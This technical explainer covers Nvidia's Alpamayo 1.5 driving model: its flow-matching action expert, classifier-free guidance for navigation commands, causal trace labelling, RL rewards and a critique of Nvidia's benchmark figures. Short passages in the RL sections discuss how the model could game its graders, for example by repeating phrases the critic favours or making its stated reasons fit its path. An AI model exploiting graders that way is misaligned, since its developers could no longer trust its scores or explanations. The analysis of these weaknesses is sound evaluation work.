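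Aₜ₊₀.₁ = Aₜ + 0.1 × v

After ten steps, t reaches 1, and the program uses the unicycle equations to convert the result into positions. Ten steps is the default in *Alpamayo-R1*, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the same number for Alpamayo 1.5.

For example, suppose the correct curvature at one point is 0.4 in the network's scaled units, and the random starting value is −1.6. The correct direction is 0.4 − (−1.6) = 2. Each step adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the value moves from −1.6 to −1.4, then to −1.2, and reaches 0.4 after ten steps.

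Here the network predicted the right answer, so a single full-length step would have been enough. Small steps are useful when more than one answer is reasonable. For example, if an object lies in the middle of a wide road, half the drivers in the training data might pass it on the left (+1) and half on the right (−1). A network trained to give a single guess with the smallest squared error would output the average, 0, which leads straight into the object.

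With flow matching, the result depends on the starting noise. Suppose the starting value is 0.5 and the action expert has learned its task perfectly. At first the noisy value is weak evidence for either side, so the predicted direction points towards the average, and the value falls to about 0.35 after four steps. It is still positive, though, and as the share of noise in the mixture shrinks, a positive value becomes stronger evidence for passing on the left. The predicted direction turns upwards, and the last five steps take the value to 1. A starting value of −0.5 mirrors this route and ends at −1. Both results are sensible plans that avoid the object.

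The real action expert does this with 128 numbers at once, using attention to adjust each one based on the others. For example, to turn left, the car needs to slow down before the curvature increases.

### Why six samples can give six different plans

By default the released Alpamayo 1 code produces one trajectory. When a developer asks for six, as in the minADE6 test, the program makes six copies of the input and generates a separate reasoning trace and trajectory for each. According to Jeon and colleagues, the results vary because the random choice of words can lead to different traces and because the action expert starts from different noise each time.

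At the crossroads, the oncoming car might be a reason to wait in one trace, while in another the gap is large enough to turn. Two identical traces can also lead to different paths, because one set of starting noise may become a slow, wide turn and another a quicker one. On an empty straight road, the six plans may be almost the same, since the training data contains few other reasonable ways to drive there.

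The noise seems to contribute most of the variety, at least in Alpamayo 1. Jeon and colleagues changed the program so that all the trajectories shared a single trace, and found no meaningful loss of variety. This result may not fully apply to 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of replacing the trace was three to five times as strong in 1.5 as in Alpamayo 1, so six different traces may also add more variety in 1.5.

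If a developer runs the model once without an instruction and once with "turn left", the two paths may differ simply because the starting noise differs. A fair test of the command uses the same noise in both runs. Seo and Joa point out that the action expert always returns the same plan when the context and noise are fixed.

### Two routes from a command to the path

The instruction "turn left in 30m" can influence the path directly. The cache holds keys and values for its tokens, as it does for all others, and the action expert can attend to them at each of its ten steps. So the car could turn left even if the reasoning trace mentioned only the oncoming vehicle.

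The instruction can also affect the path through the reasoning trace. The backbone uses the instruction when it generates the trace, which may then state a decision to turn left, and the action expert also attends to the stored state of those words. Nvidia intended traces to work this way, and its guidelines for labelling training examples list "routing intent", such as the lane a car needs for its turn, among the causes a trace can name.

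Seo and Joa describe both routes when they write that the action expert's context holds the observation, the instruction and the trace. The information is therefore available to the action expert, but training determines how much weight it gets. An expert trained mostly on scenes where the road alone made the next move obvious could learn to give the instruction little weight.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning trace affects the planned path. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator on an empty city road and replaced its trace with text about a car that required braking, while keeping the images and the noise the same. The planned distance over the next two seconds fell by 0.39 metres on average. A trace that called for acceleration increased it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own trace through the same procedure left the path unchanged, so the procedure itself was not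 causing the effect. Nguyen and colleagues regard the sizes of these effects as upper limits because the simulator's computer-generated images look different from the real video in Nvidia's training data, which probably made the model rely less on the images.

This is good evidence that changing a trace can change the path. But for a navigation instruction to work by the indirect route, it must first produce the right trace, and the experiment did not test that step.

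The routes are also hard to separate completely. The backbone processes the instruction before it computes the keys and values for each word in the trace, so those keys and values may carry information about the command even if the trace never mentions a left turn. Removing the instruction from the cache just before the action expert starts would block the direct route, but some of the instruction's influence could remain in what is stored for the other words.

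In the Alpamayo 1 code, the images come before the text, and in this type of language model a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If 1.5 uses the same order, the stored state of the images is identical whether the instruction is to turn left or right, so the command could not make the backbone encode the left side of the road in more detail. It could influence only later tokens, including which parts of the images they draw on, and then the action expert.

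The instruction and the reasoning trace can conflict. For example, the instruction might call for a left turn while the trace gives a reason to continue straight, such as a closed side road. The architecture doesn't fix which takes priority. The action expert combines everything in the cache using weights learned in training. This flexibility is useful when following a command would take the car into a barrier, but it also means that something else in the scene can override a safe command.

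### Exaggerating the effect of a command

If a model responds too weakly to an instruction, developers can strengthen the instruction's effect while the model runs, without retraining it. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, became common in image generators, where it makes pictures match their text descriptions more closely. The name distinguishes it from methods that needed a second network, a classifier, to steer the output.

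At each of the ten steps, the program asks for two predicted directions, one with the command and one without it. It then combines them:

v = v_without + w(v_with − v_without)

The difference in brackets is the effect of the command, and the weight w scales it. With w = 0 the command has no effect, and with w = 1 the formula gives v_with, the model's ordinary prediction. Any value above 1 exaggerates the difference.

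For example, one of the numbers for the car at the crossroads represents curvature two seconds ahead, and positive values mean left. Without the command, the action expert's predicted direction for this number is 0.2. With "turn left in 30m" it is 0.5, so the command adds 0.3. At w = 3 the guided direction is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, so one step of 0.1 moves the number by 0.11 instead of 0.05. But the final turn won't necessarily be three times as sharp, because the action expert makes new predictions from the changed numbers after every step.

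The network must also be able to predict sensibly without the command. *VQActFlow* (2026), a robot-arm paper that uses the same technique, describes the usual solution. During training, developers replace the conditioning input with an empty placeholder in a random fraction of examples, so the same network learns to predict both with and without it.

Guidance only multiplies a difference that the model already produces. If the command has no effect on the prediction, v_with and v_without are equal, and no value of w changes the result. If the command shifts the prediction the wrong way, guidance makes the error larger. Suppose "turn left" lowered the direction in the example from 0.2 to 0.1. With w = 3, the result would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the car would begin to steer right.

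The guidance weight can also be too high. The guided value of 1.1 is larger than either of the action expert's own predictions, so it is not a value the network predicted as likely. High weights can push a plan beyond the range of normal driving, with a turn that is too sharp or too early, and the unicycle equations would still make the path look smooth. Guidance also doesn't guarantee that the finished path will follow the command, because the formula includes no check for this.

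Developers have to decide whether the prediction made without the command should reuse the reasoning trace that the backbone generated with it. If the program reuses that trace, the command still influences both predictions indirectly, so guidance mainly amplifies the command's direct effect. If the program generates a new trace without the command, guidance amplifies both the direct and indirect effects, but it also amplifies any accidental differences between the two traces.

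Seo and Joa applied the same formula to Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace. They kept the images and the instruction in both predictions and removed only the trace from one, so that w controlled how strongly the trace steered the plan. They used weights both above and below 1, since a wrong or misleading trace should have less influence. Their work shows that guidance is possible with 1.5's action expert, but their method is an outside addition and doesn't amplify navigation commands.

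### Whether Alpamayo 1.5 uses guidance

Nvidia documents guidance for navigation most clearly for Alpamayo 2 Super. Its technical post on that model includes a configuration file for the AlpaSim simulator with a setting for "classifier-free guidance navigation sampling". The setting is off by default and, according to a comment in the file, needs two graphics processors with at least 70 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia also notes on its August reference page that the feature was off when it measured the memory use of Alpamayo 2 Super.

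*doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how driving models respond to passengers' instructions, gives w = 3 as the released default for the same model. This does not necessarily conflict with the simulator file, which determines whether guidance is on in AlpaSim. The value w = 3 is probably the strength the model's code uses once guidance is on.

There is less evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 uses classifier-free guidance. Nvidia's model card doesn't mention the technique, and the card's term "navigation guidance" refers to the route instruction itself. *NVIDIA Alpamayo: Deep Practical Guide*, written by an outside developer, lists about 40 gigabytes of memory for generating 16 trajectories and about 60 for "Multi-sample with CFG" (CFG is the usual abbreviation for classifier-free guidance). The guide's table doesn't separate Alpamayo 1 from 1.5, but the entry most likely refers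 to 1.5 because Alpamayo 1 had no navigation command to amplify. The extra memory is also consistent with the technique, since the program has to keep a second cache for the prediction without the command.

The guide isn't an ideal source because it gives an older base model for Alpamayo 1's backbone than the one Jeon and colleagues found in the released code, and it doesn't explain which part of the input the guidance applies to. Roy and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 at w = 1, which gives the same result as no guidance. Most likely, Nvidia's code for 1.5 offers guidance as an option for developers with enough memory, and without it the model responds to commands only as it learned to in training.

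## How the model was trained to reason and to act on its reasons

*Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia's paper on the first Alpamayo model, divides the training into three stages. The model first learns to output driving actions. It then learns to imitate written explanations of human driving decisions. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which other programs score the model's own attempts. Nvidia left RL out of the released Alpamayo 1 and included it in 1.5. Nvidia notes on its reference page that 1.5 has no separate paper, so *Alpamayo-R1* is the best guide to how 1.5 was trained, although some details have probably changed.

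### Learning to output actions

The Cosmos-Reason backbone of the first Alpamayo had already learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. Nvidia then added 100,000 driving examples with labels for the important objects and a reason for the next action.

Such a model can describe a junction, but its vocabulary has no tokens for the movements needed to drive through it, so Nvidia adds them. The program divides the range of possible accelerations and the range of possible curvatures into equal intervals and gives each interval its own token. If one interval ran from −1.05 to −0.95 m/s², for example, braking at 0.98 and at 1.03 m/s² would produce the same token. The backbone then learns to predict the 128 tokens of a recorded path one after another, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

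These tokens are useful in training, even though the action expert generates the path when the model drives. They put words and movements into a single sequence, so the backbone can learn which movements usually follow which explanations. They also make RL easier. RL requires the probability of each attempt, which a program can calculate for a sequence of tokens by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens.

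The action expert learns from the same recordings through flow matching, but Nvidia prevents its errors from changing the backbone, so the expert has to work with whatever the backbone's cache contains. If the backbone stored a navigation command poorly, training could fix that only through mistakes in the backbone's own tokens, not through a bad path from the expert.

### How Nvidia labelled human decisions

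For the second stage, the model needs examples of good reasoning traces. Researchers had published several collections of explained driving scenes, but *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes many of the explanations as vague or unrelated to what the driver did. Some advise caution, which doesn't specify a movement, or mention sunny weather, which rarely causes one. In one of the paper's examples, the car went straight despite a navigation command to turn left, and the explanation was that the command "might be for a later point".

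Nvidia built its own dataset, Chain of Causation (CoC), with a stricter procedure. Software first applies rules for 16 kinds of situation, such as a vehicle cutting in or a speed bump, to find 20-second clips in the recordings that contain a driving decision. This removes uneventful driving, from which a model would learn little about causes.

The next task is to find the keyframe, the moment just before the decision affects the car. When a driver reacts to an event, the keyframe is usually about 0.5 seconds before the car starts to brake or steer. For a traffic light, it can't be earlier than the light change. For decisions that take longer to prepare, such as a lane change that has to wait for a gap, Nvidia labels moments from a longer period.

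Annotators watch the two seconds before the keyframe and list whatever might influence the driver. Then they watch the next six seconds and use a closed list to record what the driver did first. The list has seven decisions about speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight about sideways movement, such as changing lanes or shifting within the lane. Annotators can choose at most one of each kind. Finally, they write a trace that connects the decision to causes they have listed.

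Suppose a car is driving along a high street, and the driver begins to brake nine seconds into the clip. The keyframe is at 8.5 seconds, so the annotator looks for causes between 6.5 and 8.5 seconds. During that time, a woman with a pram steps onto a crossing ahead. The sun is shining, and parked vehicles line the road. At ten seconds, a cyclist comes out from behind a parked lorry, and the driver brakes harder.

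The annotator records the woman, her position and that she is crossing. The later video shows the driver slowing to let her pass, so the decision about speed is to yield. The decision about sideways movement is "None", because the car stays in its lane. The trace might be "Yield to the pedestrian with a pram entering the crossing". The annotator leaves out the sunshine and the parked vehicles because they didn't cause the braking, and the cyclist because they weren't visible before the keyframe.

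Hiding the future matters because the model won't have it when it drives. If the trace mentioned the cyclist, the model would have to learn to describe someone who appears nowhere in its input. It could only do this by guessing, and might later report nonexistent cyclists behind other parked lorries. Nvidia's labelling tool separates the two parts of the video to make this mistake less likely.

The two-second window may still be too long for Alpamayo 1.5, whose images cover only the last 0.4 seconds. Under the paper's rules, a trace could include a pedestrian who does not appear in any of the images. Nvidia may have changed the window for later models, but it does not specify one on the model card for 1.5.

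Annotators also have to prefer the immediate cause. If a car is third in the queue at a red light, the trace should name the stopped car in front, not the light. A second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors also review 10 to 20% of them.

Even a careful label is an inference, because nobody asks the driver, who may have slowed down for a reason the video doesn't show. The causes in CoC traces fit the evidence, so a model that imitates them learns to produce plausible causes too.

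### Labelling at a larger scale

According to *Alpamayo-R1*, people need to verify only about 10% of the data. To label data automatically, software detects small changes in the car's movement, such as the start of gentle braking, and treats each one as a possible decision. It then sends the scene to a large vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5, with two video frames per second and data on the car's speed and path. The prompt instructs the model to find causes in the first two seconds and use the next six to identify the decision. This separation seems to depend on the model following its prompt, so future events may sometimes have been included among the causes.

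Nvidia checked the labels on 2,000 samples by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the connection between them. It found that GPT-5's grading agreed with humans' 92% of the time. The structured traces scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

The large gain suggests that the structure helped, but the comparison favoured Nvidia's format. The questions cover elements that a CoC trace must contain, while a free-form explanation may not state a decision. GPT-5 may also have graded its own output, though the 92% agreement with people makes this less of a concern.

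Nvidia has since released a tool that developers can use to label their own recordings without human annotators. Developers can connect the tool to a commercial model or run, on their own computers, a version of Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Why imitation was not enough

In the second training stage, the model learns to reproduce both the trace and the action tokens for each labelled scene. The quantity that training increases is the log-probability of the two together, which splits into two parts:

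log P(trace, actions | scene) = log P(trace | scene) + log P(actions | scene, trace)

The last term allows the actions to depend on the trace but doesn't require it. If the images alone are enough to predict what the driver did, the model can ignore the trace and still score well. Another problem is that during imitation the actions always follow a trace from the dataset, while on the road they follow one the model has just generated, which may be wrong.

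*Alpamayo-R1* includes examples of both kinds of failure from a model trained only by imitation. At roadworks, the model described following a red car in smooth traffic and missed the construction barriers. At a stop sign, its reasoning trace correctly included stopping and then setting off again, but its path stopped halfway and never continued.

### Three rewards for each attempt

Researchers call each of the model's attempts, consisting of a trace and a path, a rollout. Nvidia scores every rollout in three ways.

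The reasoning reward is a score from 0 to 5, given by a separate model called the critic. The critic receives the camera images from the last moment before the decision, the trace from the dataset and the trace from the rollout. It gives a 5 if the behaviour and causes in the rollout's trace both match those in the dataset's, a 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 if the rollout's trace is unrelated to the dataset's or contradicts it.

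Nvidia justifies using a critic by arguing that judging an explanation is easier than writing one. This is plausible, but the critic gets only one moment from each camera, so it can't directly determine whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. It also relies on the dataset's trace, so if an automatic labeller chose the wrong cause, the critic may give a low score to a rollout with the right one.

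The consistency reward is 1 or 0. A program breaks the path into simple movements, extracts the intended manoeuvre from the trace and checks whether the two match in both speed and steering. "Yield to the pedestrian" scores 1 with a path that slows down and 0 with one that keeps its speed. If the program can't extract a decision from the trace, the reward is also 0.

This check ignores the stated cause. If the model wrote "Yield to the cyclist" and followed the same braking path, it would score 1 even if there were no cyclist, and only the critic could catch the mistake. The model can also earn the reward by changing its path to fit the text or its text to fit the path, so a high score doesn't prove that the reasons control the driving. Outside researchers have tested separately whether they do.

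The path-quality reward is lower when the planned path is further from the human driver's path, causes a collision, or has more jerk, meaning that the acceleration changes more abruptly. The reward therefore favours paths that are safe, comfortable and similar to human driving.

### How scores change the model

Nvidia turns the scores into training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same scene. If rollout i has the total reward rᵢ and the group's average is r̄, its advantage Aᵢ and its weight wᵢ are:

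- Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄
- wᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ)

The number β controls how strongly the method favours the best rollouts. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the scene with the pram, and their rewards are 5, 3, 3 and 1. The average is 3, so the advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1, 1 and 0.14, which add up to about 9.52. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.78, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.01.

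Training then raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its weight. The best rollout is pushed up more than seven times as strongly as either of the middle two. The worst also gets a small upward push, but it usually becomes less likely as the best one gains, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the weights would be about 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and the update would barely distinguish between good and bad rollouts.

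If all four attempts had the same reward, each would have a weight of 0.25, and there would be no basis for preferring one over another. Generating and grading attempts takes a lot of computation, so Nvidia looks for more informative scenes, where the model's own probabilities conflict with the rewards. The pram scene would be a good choice if the model had assigned the highest probability to the attempt with a reward of 1. Nvidia mixes these scenes with a similar number of random ones to keep the training varied and stable.

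The full formula also penalizes the model for becoming too different from its pre-RL version. Without this penalty, the model might learn to exploit mistakes in the grading, for instance by repeating phrases that the critic tends to score highly.

Nvidia chose action tokens partly because this kind of training can adjust their probabilities directly. But a car would follow the path the action expert generates, so the expert also has to respond to what the backbone has learned, either through the cache or through its own further training.

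### What each reward changed

Nvidia tested the rewards on an Alpamayo model with 0.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of Alpamayo 1.5. The results below are for the most likely of six rollouts in each scene. The second column gives the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Distance from human path | Reasoning score (0–5) | Reasoning-action consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
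|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| RL with reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| RL with reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| RL with reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations improved a lot, but the paths matched them less often than before and moved slightly further from human driving. More convincing explanations can therefore mislead anyone who judges a driving model by them.

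Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and brought the paths closer to human driving, although neither reward measures distance from the human path. A likely explanation is that the reasoning reward pushed the traces towards the human driver's decisions, and the consistency reward then pushed the paths towards the traces.

Adding the consistency reward did not make the paths clearly safer. A model can carry out a bad decision consistently, and the rate of close encounters with other road users was 6.2%, compared with 5.8% for the reasoning reward alone. The rate fell to 3.7% only when Nvidia added a safety reward that penalizes dangerous or physically implausible paths. The reasoning and consistency scores then dropped slightly.

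Nvidia measured the gains in reasoning and consistency with the same kinds of grader that it used as rewards, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the graders score highly. The paper also gives no error ranges for these results, so small differences, such as the one between 1.92 and 1.94 metres, may be due to chance. The fall in consistency from 0.62 to 0.53 and the rise to 0.85 are harder to dismiss as chance.

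Nvidia often says the experiment improved reasoning quality by 45% and consistency by 37%. Those figures come from the version without the safety reward. With the safety reward, the gains were about 42% and 34%.

Nvidia repeats the 45% and 37% on the model card for Alpamayo 1.5, followed by what looks like a forgotten internal note, "TODO: update the number when have 10B model". The figures therefore describe the small model, not 1.5. In its March technical post, Nvidia credits RL with specific improvements in 1.5 but doesn't compare the model before and after RL.

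### The training data for Alpamayo 1.5

Alpamayo 1.5 learned from 80,000 hours of driving, the same amount as the model in the paper, but from 3 million CoC traces instead of 700,000. Nvidia lists both human and automatic labelling on the 1.5 model card but doesn't say how much of each it used. If people had again verified about 10% of the traces, they would have checked around 300,000, so the share they verified may well be lower for 1.5.

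Nvidia also used 17 public datasets, many of them made up of questions and answers about driving scenes. One of them, LingoQA, also supplies a benchmark that Nvidia uses to test the model. Another, Drive-Action, includes questions about following navigation, according to *Alpamayo-R1*. Such questions might help the model understand a route instruction, but answering them is a different task from planning a path that follows the instruction.

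Nvidia has disclosed much less about the route instructions that made 1.5 "steerable". It gives no examples and does not say how many there were or how it made them. The easiest method would be to derive them from the recorded drives. If a car turned left 200 metres after a recorded scene, a program could add "turn left in 200m" to that scene.

Instructions made this way would always match what the driver did next. The model would practise left and right turns in different recordings, but would never receive an instruction that was impossible or came too late. It would also never receive two different instructions for the same moment, although Nvidia recommends doing this with the finished model to explore alternatives. Instructions from real navigation systems would include some that the driver missed or ignored, and would probably teach the model more about such cases. Nvidia may have used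 either method, or both.

Nvidia also hasn't disclosed whether it rewarded 1.5 for following instructions. None of the three rewards in the paper directly measures whether the model does so. If the instruction is to turn left, but the model writes "Continue straight" and plans a straight path, its consistency reward is still 1. The other two rewards would penalize the mistake if the human driver had turned left, because the path would be far from the driver's and the trace would describe the wrong decision. But they encourage the model to follow an instruction only when it matches what the driver did in the recording.

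Developers can now train the model further themselves. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces AlpaGym, a system for reinforcement learning inside the AlpaSim simulator. Nvidia announced AlpaGym more than two months after it released Alpamayo 1.5. Training in AlpaGym is closed-loop, so if the model brakes too late, it has to respond to the situation that follows.

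In a developer tutorial, Nvidia suggests starting with a simple reward that adds 1 for each unit of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and 0.01 for each unit of distance from the recorded path. The reward doesn't score the reasoning trace or directly measure whether the car obeyed a text instruction, so a developer who wanted the model to follow instructions more reliably would have to add a term for that.

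## Nvidia's own test results

Nvidia's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 lists one score each for distance from the human driver's path, simulated driving and question answering. It also lists several percentages from the 2025 paper, most of which are for much smaller models.

According to its model card, Alpamayo 1 was tested on the same number of scenes as 1.5 in the first two tests. In August 2026, when Nvidia introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, it published new scores for the same 1.5 model on different test sets.

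| Test | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5, model card | Alpamayo 1.5, August retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE6 over 6.4 seconds (lower is better) | 1.22 m on 937 samples | 1.11 m on 937 samples | 0.916 m on 1,434 samples |
| AlpaSim score (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.01 on 910 scenarios | 0.81 ± 0.01 on 910 scenarios | 1.37 ± 0.10 on 913 scenarios |
| LingoQA score (higher is better) | Not reported | 74.2 | 74.2 |

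### Distance from the human path

The 937 samples are difficult moments from Nvidia's public driving data. On average, the closest of the six paths was 1.22 metres from the human driver's for Alpamayo 1 and 1.11 metres for Alpamayo 1.5, a 9% improvement.

Nvidia describes its evaluation scenes as rare situations, such as complex junctions, vehicles cutting in and bad weather, but the model card doesn't explain how Nvidia chose these 937 scenes. A developer posted on the model's discussion page to ask what they were. The card also gives no error range for the distances, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on the selection.

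It is also unclear whether 1.5 received route instructions during the test. Alpamayo 1 couldn't accept them. In an earlier experiment with a small Alpamayo model, adding the route reduced the error by 17%, so if Nvidia gave 1.5 the route, that could account for the whole 9%. The comparison would then still help developers choose between the two models, but it wouldn't show that 1.5 handles difficult traffic better.

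In the August retest, the error for 1.5 fell from 1.11 to 0.916 metres, about 17%, although Nvidia hadn't changed the model. The new samples may have been easier on average, or Nvidia may have changed the test settings. Yet Nvidia's reference page lists 0.916 beside 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1, which looks like a 25% improvement, when the gain on matching tests was 9%. The page also lists simulation scores of 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 and 1.37 for 1.5, which looks like a gain of 88%, when the gain on matching tests was 11%.

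In a note on the page, Nvidia attributes the older set sizes, 910 and 937, to "at least one widely syndicated third-party write-up", but they also appear on Nvidia's own model cards for both older models.

### Driving in simulation

*Alpamayo-R1* contains the fullest account of how Nvidia runs a test in AlpaSim. A separate controller steers the simulated car along the model's planned path, using equations for how a car responds to steering and braking. A run stops early if the car leaves the road or has a close encounter with another road user.

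The paper defines the AlpaSim score as the average number of kilometres driven between such events. A second version, the at-fault score, leaves out events in which another vehicle comes too close from behind.

The meaning of the newer scores is less certain, because neither the model cards for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 nor Nvidia's August post gives a unit or definition. Scores of 1.37 and 1.50 can't be the fraction of scenarios a model completed, since that can't exceed 1. Kilometres are still the most likely unit, in which case a score of 0.81 would mean an incident about every 810 metres.

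The test uses short scenes and concentrates on difficult ones. The same result in ordinary traffic would be terrible. If each scene lasts 20 seconds and the car averages 10 metres per second, a full scene covers 200 metres, so 810 metres is about four scenes. In an outside test reported in *SIMFORGE D1.5*, a page for another driving model, Alpamayo 1.5 failed at a similar rate, with 23 driving failures in 94 scenes. That test used a different score and ran each scene only once.

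The August score is harder to explain. The model hadn't changed, but its score rose from 0.81 to 1.37 on a set with only three more scenarios. Nvidia may have replaced many of the scenes or changed the scoring, perhaps by switching to the at-fault score. In the paper, the Alpamayo model scored 0.50 when all events counted and 0.87 on the at-fault version, which is about 1.7 times as high. The August score is also about 1.7 times the earlier one. Nvidia later said its public AlpaSim competition measures how long models drive without at-fault incidents, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

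The change from 0.73 to 0.81 is better evidence of progress because Nvidia reports both scores for 910 scenarios from the same dataset. The 0.08 difference is much larger than the stated range of 0.01 on each score, but Nvidia doesn't explain in the cards what that range covers. If it reflects only repeated runs of the same scenes, it is a poor guide to how the two models would compare on different roads.

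### What the simulator leaves out

The other road users in the paper's tests couldn't react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes harder than the human driver did, a van close behind keeps its recorded speed and hits it from behind. The at-fault score is partly meant to avoid blaming the model for such collisions.

Recorded traffic can also make a model look better than it is. If another driver made room for the human driver in the recording to merge, the same gap opens for the simulated car, even if its approach would have made a real driver close the gap. Nvidia acknowledges that AlpaSim captures other drivers' reactions only when it includes models of reactive behaviour. The 1.5 card doesn't indicate that the test included them.

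Another rule in *Alpamayo-R1* matters more for steering. Nvidia excludes events in which the car is more than 4 metres from its recorded path, because the reconstructed images become less reliable there. If the original driver went straight through a junction and a developer tells the model to turn left, a turn with a 20-metre radius takes the car 4 metres from the recorded path after about 13 metres. A collision with an oncoming vehicle beyond that point doesn't count. A good AlpaSim score under this rule is therefore evidence about driving roughly where the human drove, and can't show whether the car can safely follow an instruction to take a different route. The 1.5 card doesn't mention the rule, so Nvidia may have dropped or changed it.

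The scores also depend on the simulator's code being correct. On the page for Nvidia's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organizers reported that some scenes registered violations even when the car followed the recorded human path. They later found a fault that wrongly failed cars for their sideways position, and in October they corrected it, rescored the entries and updated the leaderboards. They also found a problem in the calculation of off-road driving. The competition used its own version of the code, so these faults don't show that the scores on the 1.5 card are wrong, but they are a good reason to compare AlpaSim scores only when they come from the same version.

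### Answering questions about traffic

Alpamayo 1.5 scored 74.2 on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes. The score is roughly the percentage of answers that an automatic grader, Lingo-Judge, accepts after comparing them with reference answers.

Alpamayo 1.5's score is higher than those of several general models in Nvidia's August comparison, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B at 72.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 56.0. Its two-point lead over Qwen is respectable because Alpamayo 1.5 is much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model.

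But LingoQA is also on Nvidia's list of training datasets for 1.5. Developers normally keep a dataset's training and test questions separate, so this doesn't mean that the model saw the test questions. Training on similar questions would still teach it which details to mention and how long its answers should be. General models without that practice could lose points for correct answers worded differently from the reference answers.

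The score therefore reflects both an understanding of traffic and familiarity with this test. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a score of 66.2 for Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason model, which had not been trained on LingoQA. The eight-point difference could come from the newer backbone in 1.5, training on LingoQA or other training data.

The paper gives a rival model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a score of 62.2, and the August post gives the same score to the 72-billion-parameter version. This may be a coincidence, or Nvidia may have copied the number from one model to the other.

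Nvidia's newer Physical AI AV Reasoning Benchmark tests written reasoning about unusual driving scenes. Nvidia reports that Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414 on it and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. Alpamayo is a much smaller, specialised model that also plans a path, but the result suggests that driving data alone isn't enough to make a model the best at explaining traffic.

### The percentages from the 2025 paper

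The most quoted Alpamayo results are five percentages from *Alpamayo-R1* that Nvidia repeats on the 1.5 card. The leftover internal note beside them ends with "Reminder not to publish". The gains of 45% in reasoning and 37% in consistency come from the RL experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the other three come from comparing models with and without reasoning traces. None of the five comes from a comparison between Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

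| Claim | What changed in the test | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12% better planning | minADE6 fell from 0.994 to 0.868 m when the model learned to reason | 0.5 billion parameters |
| 35% fewer off-road events | The rate fell from 17% to 11% of simulated scenarios | Size not given with the result |
| 25% fewer close encounters | The rate fell from 4% to 3% of simulated scenarios | Size not given with the result |

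The card gives 0.868 metres over six seconds on an internal test set and 1.11 metres over 6.4 seconds on the public samples. Because the time spans and test data differ, the gap between the figures doesn't necessarily mean the larger model is worse.

For the planning result, Nvidia trained two versions of the small model on the same scenes, one on the paths alone and the other on the paths and the reasoning traces. A third version, which learned short manoeuvre labels instead of full explanations, had an error of 0.928 metres. The labels alone therefore gave about half the improvement, and the written causes added the rest. The 12% reduction was measured on difficult scenes. On more ordinary scenes, reasoning reduced the error by about 5% with route information and less than 2% without it.

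Reasoning may help larger models more. Without route information, it lowered the error of a 3-billion-parameter model by 7%, from 0.976 to 0.908 metres, compared with less than 2% for the smaller model. But two model sizes are too few to predict the benefit at 10 billion parameters, and Nvidia has not published the same test for Alpamayo 1.5.

The two simulation claims are based on 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, which Nvidia chose for their dense interactions between road users. Nvidia compared a reasoning model with one trained to output only paths, and gave neither a route.

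| Measure | Paths only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road rate | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter rate | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| AlpaSim score, at fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The 25% reduction in close encounters is almost meaningless, because the difference is one percentage point, or less than one of the 75 scenarios. The ranges are 1% to 7% for the first model and 1% to 5% for the second, so the results are compatible with a large improvement, no improvement or a small deterioration. The off-road result is stronger because its ranges don't overlap, although 75 scenarios is still a small sample. Nvidia's reference page applies the 35% reduction to close encounters, but in the paper that figure is for the off-road result.

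The at-fault scores are practically identical, which weakens the claim that reasoning made driving safer. They also don't fit the paper's definition well. Close encounters made up only 4 of the first model's 21 percentage points of events, so ignoring all of them should have raised its score from 0.38 to about 0.47, but the reported score is 0.86. Perhaps Nvidia treated off-road events differently in the at-fault version. Without knowing that, it is hard to judge how much weight to give the last row.

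*Alpamayo-R1* reports a clearer simulation result for how the model generates its path, rather than how it reasons. Compared with a version that generated the path as a sequence of tokens, flow matching raised the at-fault score from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34 and the share of paths with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. This supports using a separate action expert, as both released models do.

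### What the route experiment shows

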